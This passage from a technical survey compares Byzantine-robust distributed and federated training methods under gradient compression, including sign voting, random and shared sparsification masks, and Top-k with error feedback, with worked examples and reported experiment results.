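| 0.1 | 54% | 7% |

A model moves down this table as it trains, because gradients shrink as the loss approaches a minimum while the noise remains. When Bernstein and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, every coordinate's gradient had fallen below 1.15 times its noise by about the 40th pass through the data.

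With a fixed batch size, informed attackers therefore create an error floor even if all workers have the same data. If 10% of workers are Byzantine, the vote favors the wrong sign once a coordinate's gradient falls below about 0.14 times its noise. Mengoli and colleagues' theorem, like the original, uses a batch size that grows with the number of rounds. It also assumes that the condition on p holds in every coordinate, although they acknowledge that p falls to one half as the gradient approaches zero.

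### How many attackers the vote survived

Bernstein and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with workers voting with the signs of their momentum instead of their latest gradients. The model still learned when one, two or three of the seven workers inverted their signs. With three (43%), training was slightly unstable until the researchers lowered the step size. They present the accuracies only as curves.

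On CIFAR-10, again with seven workers, they compared the vote with MultiKrum set to tolerate two attackers, the most it allows with seven workers. MultiKrum failed abruptly when there were more than two attackers, while the vote lost accuracy gradually as their number grew. In separate tests without attackers, voting shortened ImageNet training by about 25%, with slightly lower test accuracy.

*Election Coding for Distributed Learning* (Sohn, Han and colleagues, 2019) found majority vote less tolerant of the same kind of attack. The experiments trained a smaller classifier on CIFAR-10 with momentum. When three of nine workers inverted their signs, training took 750 minutes to reach 79% accuracy and never reached 88%. When two of five did, accuracy never reached 60%.

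Batch size may explain part of such differences. Mengoli and colleagues trained on handwritten digits with 27 workers. The attackers pooled their own gradients to estimate the true signs, then voted for the opposite. With batches of 64, training failed once more than 33% of workers were attackers, but with batches of 512 it succeeded even at 48%. The theory guarantees success at 48% only if honest workers get the sign right over 96% of the time, but these attackers were weaker than those in the theorem because they could only estimate the true gradient.

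### Failure on unequal data

Suppose three honest workers with different data have gradients −1, −1 and +4 in some coordinate. The mean is +2/3, so the parameter should decrease, but the workers vote two to one for the negative sign and the update increases it. Larger batches cannot help, because these gradients have no sampling noise.

*Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains the failure. It proves that, for an odd number of workers, the vote equals the sign of the coordinate-wise median whenever the median is not zero. Training by vote therefore settles where the median gradient is zero, and the mean gradient there can be large.

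In one example, three workers, none of them Byzantine, have the losses (x − 1)²/2, (x − 2)²/2 and (x − 10)²/2. The average loss is lowest at x = 4.33, but the majority vote moves the model to x = 2 and keeps it there. The squared gradient of the average loss at x = 2 is 5.4, about a third of ζ².

A minority of workers with rare data can thus be outvoted every time, much as the median-type rules ignored the rarer digits in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiment. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2020) found in *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* that plain sign voting essentially failed on handwritten digits when each worker held images of only one digit, even without attackers.

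### Randomised signs

Jin and colleagues address this problem by making the probability of each vote depend on the size of the gradient. A worker with gradient g in some coordinate sends +1 with probability (b + g)/(2b) and −1 otherwise, where b is at least the magnitude of any honest worker's gradient in that coordinate. The message is still one bit, but its expected value is now g/b.

With b = 4, each worker whose gradient is −1 votes plus with probability 3/8, and the worker whose gradient is +4 always votes plus. The majority vote is then correctly positive 61% of the time instead of never. With many more workers in the same proportions, it would almost always be correct.

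This is equivalent to adding uniform noise between −b and b before taking the sign. Chen and colleagues had proposed the same fix with other symmetric noise, such as normal noise, and proved that the gap between the median and the mean shrinks to zero as the noise grows.

Randomisation slows training. *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025) reports that the proved bound on the gradient norm after T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/8) for Jin and colleagues' method, compared with T^(−1/4) for plain voting on equal data. Halving the bound therefore takes 256 times as many rounds with their method and 16 times as many with plain voting.

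It also makes honest votes easier to overturn. The expected sum of the honest votes is the sum of the honest gradients divided by b, so the honest side wins on average only if

f < |Σ gᵢ| / b

where the sum runs over the honest workers. In the small example the right-hand side is 2/4, so the repair cannot withstand even one attacker. With 33 honest workers in the same proportions it can withstand five. As the honest gradients come to cancel near the end of training, the number falls towards zero.

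Jin and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with 31 honest workers, adding up to four attackers that knew the true gradient. These are the test accuracies:

| Attackers | Plain signs, 2 digits per worker | Randomised, 2 digits | Plain signs, 4 digits | Randomised, 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 92.3% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 92.7% | 87.3% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 84.5% | 81.5% | 92.3% |

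The randomised method set b in every coordinate to its best possible value, the largest honest gradient. A real server would not have access to this value, and a larger b weakens the defence.

In *Distributed Non-Convex Optimization with One-Bit Compressors on Heterogeneous Data*, Xiang and Su (2022) argue that Jin and colleagues' analysis has major flaws. In their version, workers clip each coordinate to [−B, B] and use b = B + β, where a positive β adds privacy. Their guarantee allows the set of Byzantine workers to change every round, but leaves an error of order (B + β)fd/n in the gradient's ℓ1 norm. Each coordinate contributes about (B + β)f/n, the gradient magnitude at which false votes cancel the honest ones.

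### Coded and weighted votes

Sohn and colleagues protect the vote by giving workers overlapping data. They divide the data into n parts and assign several to each worker, which sends the majority sign over its parts. If every worker processed all n parts, all honest workers would send the same bit and any minority of attackers would lose. Their deterministic code gives the same protection with somewhat less computation. The server always recovers the vote that n honest workers would have produced from one part each.

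For 11 workers and three attackers, this restores the accuracy of 92%, but each worker must process 8.8 parts on average instead of one. Another code requires less computation because it assigns the parts at random, but it lacks the perfect guarantee. With three attackers among nine workers and two parts per worker on average, it took 609 minutes to reach 88% accuracy, which the plain vote never reached. Neither code suits workers that cannot share their data, and both protect a majority vote that may itself be wrong when the parts differ.

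Another approach leaves the data in place and weights workers' votes unequally. In Jin and colleagues' method, the server raises a worker's weight when its signs agree with the outcome of the vote. On CIFAR-10 with five attackers, this kept accuracy almost at its attack-free level, while training with unweighted votes diverged. *SignSGD with Federated Defense* (2024) instead estimates how often each worker is wrong. A worker that always inverts its signs then becomes useful, because the server can invert them back. Attackers could exploit either scheme by voting honestly until they have gained weight.

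### Recent uses and a way around the noise assumption

Sign voting remains in use for large models. *SignMuon* (2026) applies it to pretraining with eight workers and packs eight signs into each byte. *FeedSign* (2025) reduces communication to one bit in fine-tuning. With one Byzantine worker among five, it maintained the performance of a large image model, while the same attack ruined a comparison method without voting.

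*Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* (Paul, Roy and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption of symmetric, single-peaked noise by having the server keep a running average of each worker's reports and use the sign of that average. In the example with gradients of 50 and −1, the average settles near 4.1, so its sign is correct.

As training goes on, the server gives each new report less weight and shrinks the model's steps even faster. The noise in the averaged reports therefore dies away, while the averages still keep up with the changing gradient. If workers report on all coordinates and fewer than half are Byzantine, the model converges with probability one to points where the gradient is zero. This removes the error floor that informed attackers create under plain voting with fixed batches.

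In exchange, workers send numbers instead of signs, and the server stores up to n · d averages. The method does not need synchronous rounds. In simulations on handwritten digits with 24% Byzantine workers, it reached 80% accuracy in 11 to 37 seconds, depending on the attack, while the fastest method based on robust aggregation took 223 to 420 seconds. But the workers' data were nearly alike, and the proof requires all honest workers to have the same loss.

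## Random sparsification: from separate masks to a shared mask

Sparsification keeps some coordinates at full precision and drops the rest, whereas sign voting keeps one bit of every coordinate. In the simplest version, RandK, each worker randomly picks k of the d coordinates to send, and this set is called its mask. The server sets the missing coordinates to zero and multiplies the values it receives by α = d/k. For a model with a billion parameters and α = 10, the values take up 400 megabytes instead of four gigabytes, and identifying their coordinates takes at most another 125 megabytes.

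A coordinate with value g arrives as αg with probability 1/α and as zero otherwise. Its mean is g, and its expected squared error is

(1/α)(αg − g)² + (1 − 1/α)g² = (α − 1)g²

Summed over all coordinates, the variance from masking is (α − 1)‖g‖². It grows and shrinks with the gradient, whereas the variance from sampling has a fixed bound σ². Masking does little harm in ordinary training because the workers' masks are independent, so averaging over n workers divides this variance by n.

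### Why robust rules fail on sparse gradients

Suppose there is no attacker and eight honest workers all hold the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1). Each sends one random coordinate, so α = 4. The server reconstructs vectors such as (0, 4, 0, 0) and takes their coordinate-wise median. A coordinate of the median is above zero only if at least four of the eight workers sent it, which has probability 11%. In 55% of rounds, the median is zero in all four coordinates and the model does not move. Over many rounds, each coordinate of the median averages 0.28 instead of 1.

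Compression noise does more harm when there are attackers, because robust rules cannot separate it from other disagreement between workers. In the example, each reconstructed vector lies at a squared distance of 12 from the true gradient, which has a squared length of 4. The honest spread is 10.5 on average. If two Byzantine workers join the eight honest ones, even the best possible κ of 1/3 allows a squared error of 3.5, close to the 4 needed to cancel the gradient.

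With many honest workers whose gradients have a mean squared distance of ζ² from their average, separate masks produce an expected honest spread of about

αζ² + (α − 1)‖∇L_H‖²

The first term is the ordinary disagreement between workers' gradients, multiplied by α. The second remains even when all workers have the same gradient. The (f, κ) inequality multiplies the whole sum by κ, so once κ(α − 1) reaches 1, the permitted error is at least as large in norm as the gradient at every stage of training. With κ = 1/3, this threshold is α = 4.

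### Sending changes instead of gradients

One fix is to compress the change in a worker's gradient since the previous round. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) traces the idea to a 2019 method by Mishchenko and colleagues for training without attackers. Zhu and Ling combined it with the geometric median in 2021, but their theorem covers only strongly convex losses and very light compression. If the largest curvature of the loss is a thousand times the smallest, the theorem applies only when RandK drops at most about one coordinate in ten million.

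Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, removed both restrictions with a method called Byz-VR-MARINA. The server starts with an accurate gradient estimate g, and each round then runs as follows:

1. The server sends g to all workers, together with the result of a coin toss that comes up heads with a small probability p.
2. Each worker updates its own copy of the model, θ_new = θ_old − γg.
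3. On heads, each honest worker computes the gradient at θ_new on all of its data and sends it uncompressed.
4. On tails, it draws a random batch, computes the gradient on that batch at both θ_new and θ_old, and sends the difference, compressed with its own mask.
5. On tails, the server adds g to every message it receives. In both cases it then applies a robust rule to the n resulting vectors, and the output is the new g.

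The gradient differences shrink as training converges. On an L-smooth loss, a step of length γ‖g‖ changes the gradient by at most Lγ‖g‖. If workers compute gradients on all their data, the noise from compressing the difference is therefore at most (α − 1)L²γ²‖g‖². With a step size of 0.1/L, this bound is a hundredth of the noise from compressing a gradient of length ‖g‖.

Suppose a step changes the gradient in the example from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A worker that picks the second coordinate sends its change, −0.1, which the server scales to −0.4. Adding the old estimate gives (1, 0.6, 1, 1). The squared distance from the true gradient is now 0.12 instead of 12. The median in each coordinate is still 1 in most cases, so it misses the change, but it is off by only 0.1. These errors can build up from round to round until the coin comes up heads and the workers send fresh, complete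 gradients.

Sampling noise shrinks for the same reason. The worker uses the same batch at both models, so most of the noise cancels when the models are close together. This is called variance reduction, and Gorbunov and colleagues regard it as the main benefit of the method and compression as an additional one. The attack in A Little Is Enough relies on this noise to avoid detection, so variance reduction makes it easier to detect. The server can also exclude any worker that sends more than k coordinates when the coin lands tails.

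### The cost of a shared estimate

The guarantee for Byz-VR-MARINA was the first for compressed training on non-convex losses in which Byzantine workers may send anything. With Gorbunov and colleagues' measure of robustness converted to κ, it is approximately

E‖∇L_H(θ̂)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(γT) + 12κζ²/p

where Δ has the same meaning as before. There is no σ² in the bound, and if all workers have the same data, the error floor is zero.

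That result requires every worker to compute gradients on all of its data from time to time. Gorbunov and colleagues argue that workers can realistically have the same data in collaborative projects, where every participant can access the whole dataset. But every worker must then go through the whole dataset to compute a full gradient, which is hardly practical for the text used to train a large language model.

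With unequal data, the division by p is a serious weakness because p must be small. If heads are frequent, the uncompressed messages cancel the benefit of compression. With p = 1/α, a worker sends just under 2k numbers per round on average. To keep the computation down as well, p should be at most b/N, where b is the batch size and N is the number of examples per worker. For κ = 1/3, ζ² = 0.09 and p = 0.1, the floor is 3.6, compared with 0.12 in the bound for full gradients.

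Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*, explain where this weakness comes from and remove it. On tails, the server adds its own estimate g to every honest message, and g already contains whatever influence the attackers had in earlier rounds. In their modified version, Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0, the server keeps a separate estimate for each worker and adds each message to the estimate of the worker that sent it. An honest worker's estimate then depends only on that worker's own messages. When ζ² bounds the differences between workers, the floor becomes

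(4κ + 2√(κ/(n − f))) · ζ²

which is 0.16 in the same example with eight honest workers. In exchange, the server has to store n vectors of d numbers instead of one.

### Byz-DASHA-PAGE: no uncompressed rounds

Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 still needs occasional uncompressed messages to clear accumulated errors. Rammal and colleagues' main method, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, corrects a little of the error in every round instead. Each honest worker i keeps two vectors. The first, hᵢ, is its own estimate of its gradient. The second, vᵢ, is the estimate that the server holds for it, which the worker can track because it knows what it has sent. After updating hᵢ, the worker sends

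qᵢ = C(hᵢ_new − hᵢ_old − a · (vᵢ_old − hᵢ_old))

where C is the compressor, including the scaling by α. Both sides then set vᵢ_new = vᵢ_old + qᵢ, and the server applies its robust rule to the vectors vᵢ.

The message contains the latest change in the worker's estimate, minus a fraction a of the server's existing error. On average, this multiplies the gap between vᵢ and hᵢ by 1 − a each round. For RandK, the usual choice is a = 1/(2α − 1), which is 1/7 in the example with α = 4.

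If the gradient stays at (1, 1, 1, 1) while the server's copy is wrong in some coordinate, the error there falls to 3/7 of its previous size each time the mask includes that coordinate and otherwise stays the same. The mean squared error falls by about 20% per round and goes to zero, although no worker sends a complete gradient. The same holds for a worker with unusual data, whose gradient does not vanish when the average gradient does.

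The coin toss remains, but it now affects only computation. On heads, the worker sets hᵢ to the gradient on all of its data. On tails, it adds the difference between two batch gradients to the old hᵢ. Since computing the full gradient no longer requires sending a full message, p can be b/N regardless of the compression ratio.

Byz-DASHA-PAGE improves on Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 mainly when workers use small batches. The part of the training time that depends on compression and batch size is proportional to √max(α², αN/b) for Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 and to α − 1 + √N/b for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. With 6,000 examples per worker, batches of 100 and α = 10, this factor is about 24 for Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 and about 10 for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. Both methods have the same error floor.

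All of these guarantees also assume bounded global Hessian variance, a smoothness condition that limits how quickly the differences between honest workers' gradients can change with the model parameters. This condition holds whenever each honest worker's loss is smooth.

The experiments in the two papers were small. Gorbunov and colleagues trained a linear classifier with four honest workers and one Byzantine worker, all with the same data. When the coin came up tails, each worker sent a tenth of the coordinates, and the server averaged random pairs of messages before taking the median. Byz-VR-MARINA was the only method tested that kept approaching the minimum at a steady exponential rate under the sign flipping, label flipping, A Little Is Enough and Fall of Empires attacks.

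Rammal and colleagues tested a similar classifier with 16 workers, three of them Byzantine, under the same four attacks. Both of their methods converged faster than the original Byz-VR-MARINA, and with equal data Byz-DASHA-PAGE was the fastest. With unequal data, all three methods stalled short of the solution, as the theory predicts, and the original method was furthest from it.

### One mask for all workers

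Gupta and colleagues found a simpler fix, RoSDHB, in which the server draws one random mask per round and all workers use it. The name stands for "robust sparsified distributed heavy-ball", and the heavy-ball method is an early form of momentum. Each honest worker computes its gradient and sends the k coordinates in the mask. The server scales them by α and uses them to update the momentum vector it keeps for that worker. It then applies the robust rule to the n momentum vectors and subtracts γ times the result from the model parameters.

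In the example, suppose the shared mask selects the second coordinate. All eight honest workers send 1, and the server reconstructs (0, 4, 0, 0) for each. The honest spread is zero, so any rule with a finite κ returns exactly (0, 4, 0, 0), whatever two Byzantine workers send. Another round might yield (4, 0, 0, 0), and the average over many rounds approaches (1, 1, 1, 1).

With a shared mask, the result of any single round is still far from the true gradient, at a squared distance of 12. If the eight honest workers used separate masks, averaging would reduce the squared error to 1.5, but with a shared mask they all have the same error, so averaging does not reduce it. This common error slows training, but it does not make honest workers differ from one another, so it does not help attackers hide among them.

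Momentum then averages the error over time. If the gradient stays the same, the squared error settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times its original value. For β = 0.9 this factor is 1/19, which reduces a squared error of 12 to 12/19 ≈ 0.63. This works only because the server computes the momentum after compression. If each worker averaged its gradients before compressing them, every message would add new compression noise, and nothing would average it out.

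When honest gradients differ, a shared mask multiplies their spread by α on average, giving αζ². Separate masks add (α − 1)‖∇L_H‖² to this, so sharing helps most early in training, while the average gradient is long. Near a minimum the extra term fades, and it is mainly momentum that protects the model. For gradients that hardly change, momentum reduces the spread with a shared mask from αζ² to

ζ² · (1 + (α − 1)(1 − β)/(1 + β))

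With ζ² = 0.09 and α = 10, the spread is 0.9 without momentum and 0.13 with β = 0.9. At the best possible κ of 1/3, an attacker can then move the aggregate by 0.55 without momentum and 0.21 with it, compared with 0.17 when there is no compression.

A shared mask also restricts Byzantine workers to sending values for the coordinates in it, although they know the mask in advance. When workers choose their own masks, several attackers can pick the same coordinate and concentrate their influence there.

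RoSDHB needs less memory on the workers too. Each worker stores two vectors of d numbers, the model and the gradient, while Byz-DASHA-PAGE needs four. For a model with a billion parameters, that is eight gigabytes instead of 16. The server needs the same amount of memory for both methods, and that amount grows with the number of workers. Workers using a shared mask do not need to list the coordinates they send, and if they and the server generate the masks from a common random seed, the server does not need to send the masks either. Separate masks would allow the same saving, with a different seed for each worker.

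### How compression and robustness interact

Gupta and colleagues allow the honest workers' gradients to differ more when the average gradient is long:

(1/(n − f)) Σ ‖∇Lᵢ − ∇L_H‖² ≤ ζ² + B² · ‖∇L_H‖²

where the sum runs over the honest workers. The dissimilarity factor B matters when workers' losses differ in steepness. If two honest workers have the losses x²/2 and 3x²/2, their gradients are x and 3x. The average is 2x and the spread is x², so ζ² = 0 and B² = 1/4. Both workers want the model at zero, but they disagree more the further away it is.

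Suppose that the server uses an (f, κ)-robust rule, the average honest loss is L-smooth and κB² is at most 1/7. With a step size of 1/(23,200αL), the guarantee, stated as Corollary 1 in the paper, is

E‖∇L_H(θ̂)‖² ≤ O( α/(T(1 − κB²)) + κζ²/(1 − κB²) )

If B = 0, attackers appear only in the second term, where they raise the error floor. The floor does not depend on α, so sending fewer coordinates lengthens training through the first term but does not let an attacker keep the model further from a solution in the long run.

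If B is above zero, the slowdowns from attackers and compression multiply. Even when ζ² is zero, an attacker can create a squared error of up to κB²‖∇L_H‖², which cancels part of every step and slows training by a factor of 1/(1 − κB²). Compression slows it by a further factor of α, so going from α = 10 to α = 20 adds more rounds when there are more attackers. This effect is small within the range of the theorem, where κB² is at most 1/7, so attackers can increase the number of rounds that compression adds by no more than a sixth.

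Because of the first term, the theorem also does not guarantee any saving in total communication. At α = 10 each message is a tenth as long, but the bound allows for ten times as many rounds.

Byz-DASHA-PAGE can do better here. With full gradients and the most favourable smoothness assumptions, Gupta and colleagues convert its guarantee to

O( (1 + 4(α − 1)(1/√n + √κ))/(T(1 − 2κB²)) + κζ²/(1 − 2κB²) )

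The factor 1/√n comes from averaging independent masks, which RoSDHB gives up. When there are many workers and few attackers, both 1/√n and √κ are small, so compression adds fewer rounds to Byz-DASHA-PAGE. With 1,000 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and the best possible κ, the numerator of Byz-DASHA-PAGE's first term at α = 100 is about 53, compared with 100 for RoSDHB. With ten workers, two of them Byzantine, it is about 355, and RoSDHB has the advantage.

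The following table compares the methods for workers that compute full gradients, with B = 0 and p = 1/α for the two versions of Byz-VR-MARINA. It leaves out constants, and h = n − f is the number of honest workers.

| Method | What an honest worker sends | Extra rounds due to compression | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-VR-MARINA | compressed changes, and a full gradient about once in α rounds | α(1/√h + √(κα)) | ακζ² |
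| Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 | the same | α(1/√h + √κ) | κζ² |
| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | compressed changes with a correction | α(1/√h + √κ) | κζ² |
| RoSDHB | k coordinates of the gradient, the same k for all workers | α | κζ² |

The guarantees for Byz-DASHA-PAGE and RoSDHB depend on κ and ζ² in the same way, but the constants are much smaller for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. With ten workers, two of them Byzantine, and κ = 1/3, α = 10 and B = 0, the theorem for Byz-DASHA-PAGE bounds the squared gradient norm by about 110LΔ/T + 1.7ζ² in its favourable case. The theorem for RoSDHB gives a bound of about 10,000,000LΔ/T + 72ζ².

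In return, RoSDHB does not assume bounded global Hessian variance. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the difference with two workers whose losses are Lx²/2 + x⁴/12 and Lx²/2 − x⁴/12. The average loss is a parabola, but the workers' gradients move apart ever faster as x grows, which violates the assumption. The example is somewhat artificial because the second worker's loss is unbounded below. Dropping the assumption makes no difference when each worker's loss is smooth.

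### Experiments with the shared mask

Gupta and colleagues compared RoSDHB with Byz-DASHA-PAGE on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each run had ten honest workers plus f Byzantine ones, so adding attackers did not remove honest data. The server used the trimmed mean. The MNIST model had about 12,000 parameters and trained for 250 rounds, while the CIFAR-10 model, ResNet-18, had about 11 million and trained for 300.

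The main results are for the Fall of Empires attack with one or three attackers and moderately unequal data. On MNIST, with workers sending at most a tenth of the coordinates, RoSDHB ended above 92.5% accuracy and Byz-DASHA-PAGE at about 88.5%. On CIFAR-10, RoSDHB exceeded 70% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE reached around 44%. When the researchers made the MNIST data very unequal, with one attacker and a tenth of the coordinates, RoSDHB reached 93.7% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE 71.9%.

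Compression reduced communication in practice, up to a point. The next table shows how many rounds RoSDHB needed to reach 85% accuracy on MNIST and how many gradient values each worker sent over those rounds.

| Share of coordinates sent | Rounds, 1 attacker | Rounds, 3 attackers | Values sent, 1 attacker | Values sent, 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.6 | 18.2 | 125,000 | 215,000 |
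| 50% | 10.8 | 18.4 | 64,000 | 109,000 |
| 30% | 12.0 | 21.0 | 43,000 | 75,000 |
| 10% | 20.6 | 33.4 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 5% | 81.0 | 133.8 | 48,000 | 79,000 |

Sending 10% of the coordinates doubled the number of rounds but cut total communication by about 80%. Sending 5% took four times as many rounds as sending 10%, so total communication went back up. The best ratio was 10% with either number of attackers.

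Gupta and colleagues see the predicted interaction in these results, since additional attackers add more rounds when compression is stronger. On MNIST, the relative increase was nearly constant, with going from one attacker to three multiplying the number of rounds by 1.6 to 1.75 at every ratio. That fits a bound in which the two effects multiply, although the increase is much larger than the one sixth that the theorem allows for. On CIFAR-10, attackers became relatively more harmful under stronger compression. The number of rounds needed for 40% accuracy rose by a factor of 2.4 when workers sent 75% of the coordinates, and by 3.4 when they sent 25%.

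RoSDHB was faster than Byz-DASHA-PAGE even without compression, so better handling of compression doesn't explain all of its lead. On MNIST with one attacker and no compression, RoSDHB reached 85% accuracy in 10.6 rounds and Byz-DASHA-PAGE in 19.6. Without compression, Byz-DASHA-PAGE reduces to ordinary robust gradient descent, because the correction fully restores the server's copy in every round. RoSDHB still had momentum, and its step size was two and a half times as large. The researchers chose the step sizes by tuning each method without attackers. With compression, the gap in step size grew to a factor of 20 for some ratios, and RoSDHB's lead grew too. When workers sent a tenth of the coordinates, RoSDHB needed 20.6 rounds and Byz-DASHA-PAGE needed 117.

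Every run of RoSDHB combined the shared mask with momentum on the server, so the experiments do not show how much each contributed. In the example with eight workers, momentum alone would help a great deal. With β = 0.9 and separate masks, each coordinate of a worker's momentum would have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the median would no longer be stuck at zero.

The theorem covers few of the conditions in these tests. It assumes that every honest worker computes a full gradient, as in the MNIST runs, but the CIFAR-10 runs used batches of 128. It also ties momentum to the step size. At α = 10, β must be at least 0.99994, which amounts to averaging over thousands of rounds, whereas the MNIST runs used β = 0.8 and lasted 250 rounds.

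The evaluation used only two attacks, Fall of Empires and A Little Is Enough, and RoSDHB did better under both. Against RoSDHB, the attackers searched for the attack strength that moved the aggregate furthest from the honest average. The evaluation did not test mimic, which is designed for workers with unequal data, or an attack aimed at the server's momentum. Against Byz-DASHA-PAGE, the attackers drew their masks at random like honest workers, although they could all have chosen the same coordinates.

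RandK drops coordinates regardless of their size, so if most of a gradient's length lies in a few coordinates, a random mask will usually miss them. Gupta and colleagues leave masks that adapt to the gradient for future work. Other methods, including the one in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026), let each worker send its own largest coordinates. These coordinates may differ between workers, so such methods give up the shared mask.

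## Top-k sparsification with error feedback and momentum

Top-k keeps the k coordinates of a vector that have the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. It suits gradients such as (10, 1, 1), where the largest coordinate accounts for 98% of the squared length. Each worker must send the positions of the coordinates it keeps, because the server cannot generate them from a shared random seed.

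Proofs about Top-k use only one fact about it, the contraction property. A compressor C has this property if, for every vector x,

E‖C(x) − x‖² ≤ (1 − 1/α) · ‖x‖²

For Top-k, α is again d/k. With k = 1, Top-k turns the gradient (5, 3, 2) into (5, 0, 0), with a squared error of 13, which is within the property's limit of 25.3. A random mask with scaling has an expected squared error of 76 on the same gradient, but its messages average out to (5, 3, 2) over many rounds. Top-k sends (5, 0, 0) every time, so it is biased, and averaging over rounds does not reduce its error.

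This bias can make training diverge even without an attacker. *Error Feedback for Muon and Friends* (2025) cites an example by Beznosikov and colleagues with three honest workers and strongly convex losses. At the model (2, 2, 2), the workers' gradients are (−11, 9, 9), (9, −11, 9) and (9, 9, −11). Their average is 7/3 in every coordinate, so all three parameters should decrease. But with k = 1, each worker sends only its −11, so the average message is −11/3 in every coordinate and the parameters increase. The gradients are proportional to the model's distance from the minimum at zero, so the model moves away exponentially fast.

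### Error feedback

The usual remedy is error feedback, which Seide and colleagues introduced in 2014. As *Communication-Efficient Gluon in Federated Learning* (2026) explains, the worker stores what compression left out and adds it to the next vector before compressing again. If the gradient stays at (5, 3, 2) and k = 1, the first four rounds look like this:

| Round | Gradient plus stored error | Message | New stored error |
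|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 3, 2) | (5, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 6, 4) | (0, 6, 0) | (5, 0, 4) |
| 3 | (10, 3, 6) | (10, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 6) |
| 4 | (5, 6, 8) | (0, 0, 8) | (5, 6, 0) |

The four messages add up to (15, 6, 8). Adding the stored (5, 6, 0) gives (20, 12, 8), exactly four times the gradient, so error feedback delays some coordinates but doesn't lose any.

The delay is a problem under attack because an honest message depends on the worker's past. Suppose a second honest worker has the same gradient but started one round later. When the first worker sends (0, 0, 8), the second sends (10, 0, 0). The server receives two very different messages, even though the workers' gradients are identical and there is no noise.

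Honest messages can also be much larger than honest gradients. If a gradient has 100 equal coordinates and the worker sends one per round, each message eventually carries 100 rounds' worth of one coordinate. A Byzantine worker can send an equally large value, and the server cannot check whether it comes from a real backlog because the backlog is stored only on the worker.

### Filtering messages by length

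Ghosh, Maity and colleagues (2019), in *Communication-Efficient and Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Error Feedback*, combined error feedback with a simple filter. Each honest worker computes

pᵢ = γ∇Lᵢ(θ) + eᵢ

Worker i sends C(pᵢ) and stores eᵢ_new = pᵢ − C(pᵢ). The server discards the messages with the largest norms, slightly more than the number of Byzantine workers, and subtracts the average of the rest from the model. This discards at least one honest message, so the norm of any remaining Byzantine message is at most the largest honest norm.

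However, the filter can also discard an honest worker's backlog. In the table, the message in round 3 is twice as long as the one in round 1. If the server discards it, its contents are lost for good, because the worker has already removed them from its store.

The theorem for sign voting covered only blind attackers, whereas Ghosh and colleagues allow Byzantine workers to send anything. They assume, however, that all workers' data come from the same distribution and that large deviations in a gradient coordinate are exponentially rare. They also assume that honest workers' squared gradients never exceed a bound G². *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) notes that such restrictions were common in early work on error feedback. Every worker computes its gradient on all of its data.

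Under these assumptions, the squared gradient norm approaches an error floor at a rate of 1/√T. Part of the floor comes from the finite amount of data, and another part is of order (f/n)²(α − 1)G². With 5% Byzantine workers, a filter that discards 6% of the messages and α = 10, the constants in the theorem make the second part at least 3G². The theorem already assumes that squared gradients stay below G², so its bound is not useful at that level of compression.

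In the main test of error feedback, Ghosh and colleagues fitted a linear regression with 1,000 parameters on 200 workers, 10 or 20 of them Byzantine. The workers sent scaled signs instead of their largest coordinates, and error feedback made training converge faster. But the attackers added random noise with a typical length of 100 to their gradients, which made the attacks easy to detect by length. A separate regression test used Top-k with k = 100 and 10% Byzantine workers, and the length filter did better than the trimmed mean.

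### Byz-EF21: sending what the server still lacks

Rammal and colleagues avoid the growing backlog with Byz-EF21, which builds on a newer form of error feedback called EF21. As in their Byz-DASHA-PAGE, the server and worker i both keep a copy of vᵢ, the server's current estimate of the worker's gradient. The worker compresses the difference between its new gradient and this estimate:

cᵢ = C(∇Lᵢ(θ_new) − vᵢ)

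Both sides then add cᵢ to vᵢ, and the server applies a robust rule to the n estimates.

If vᵢ starts at zero and the gradient stays at (5, 3, 2), the worker sends (5, 0, 0), then (0, 3, 0), then (0, 0, 2). After three rounds the server's estimate is exact, and the worker's later messages are zero. A worker that started later would reach the same estimate, so the honest spread falls to zero. With the older form of error feedback, the two workers' messages would keep differing.

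Byz-EF21 needs neither equally distributed data nor bounded gradients. The squared gradient norm approaches the floor at a rate of 1/T, and with the robustness measure converted to κ, the floor is

(4κ + 2√κ) · ζ²

With κ = 1/3 and ζ² = 0.09, this is 0.22, compared with 0.16 for the same group's random-mask methods with eight honest workers. The difference comes from the √κ term, which is divided by √(n − f) for the random-mask methods.

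The proof also shows no speed advantage for Top-k. Compression multiplies the number of rounds by about α(1 + √κ), while for Byz-DASHA-PAGE the factor is α(1/√(n − f) + √κ). The latter is smaller because errors from independent random masks partly cancel across workers, whereas Top-k errors may not. The bound also omits any benefit from gradients with a few large coordinates, because the contraction property must hold in the worst case, where all coordinates are equally large and choosing the largest gains nothing.

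Rammal and colleagues also extend the method to compress the server's messages. The server keeps an estimate of the model that the workers hold and sends them only the largest coordinates of the difference between its current model and that estimate. This saves bandwidth in both directions, but the two compression ratios multiply in the bound on the number of rounds. Their main experiments test only the methods that use random masks.

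Byz-EF21 requires every worker to compute its gradient on all its data in every round. With small random batches, the difference between the gradient and its estimate no longer shrinks to zero, because each gradient contains new noise. Top-k makes this worse because it tends to select coordinates where the noise is large.

### Momentum for noisy gradients

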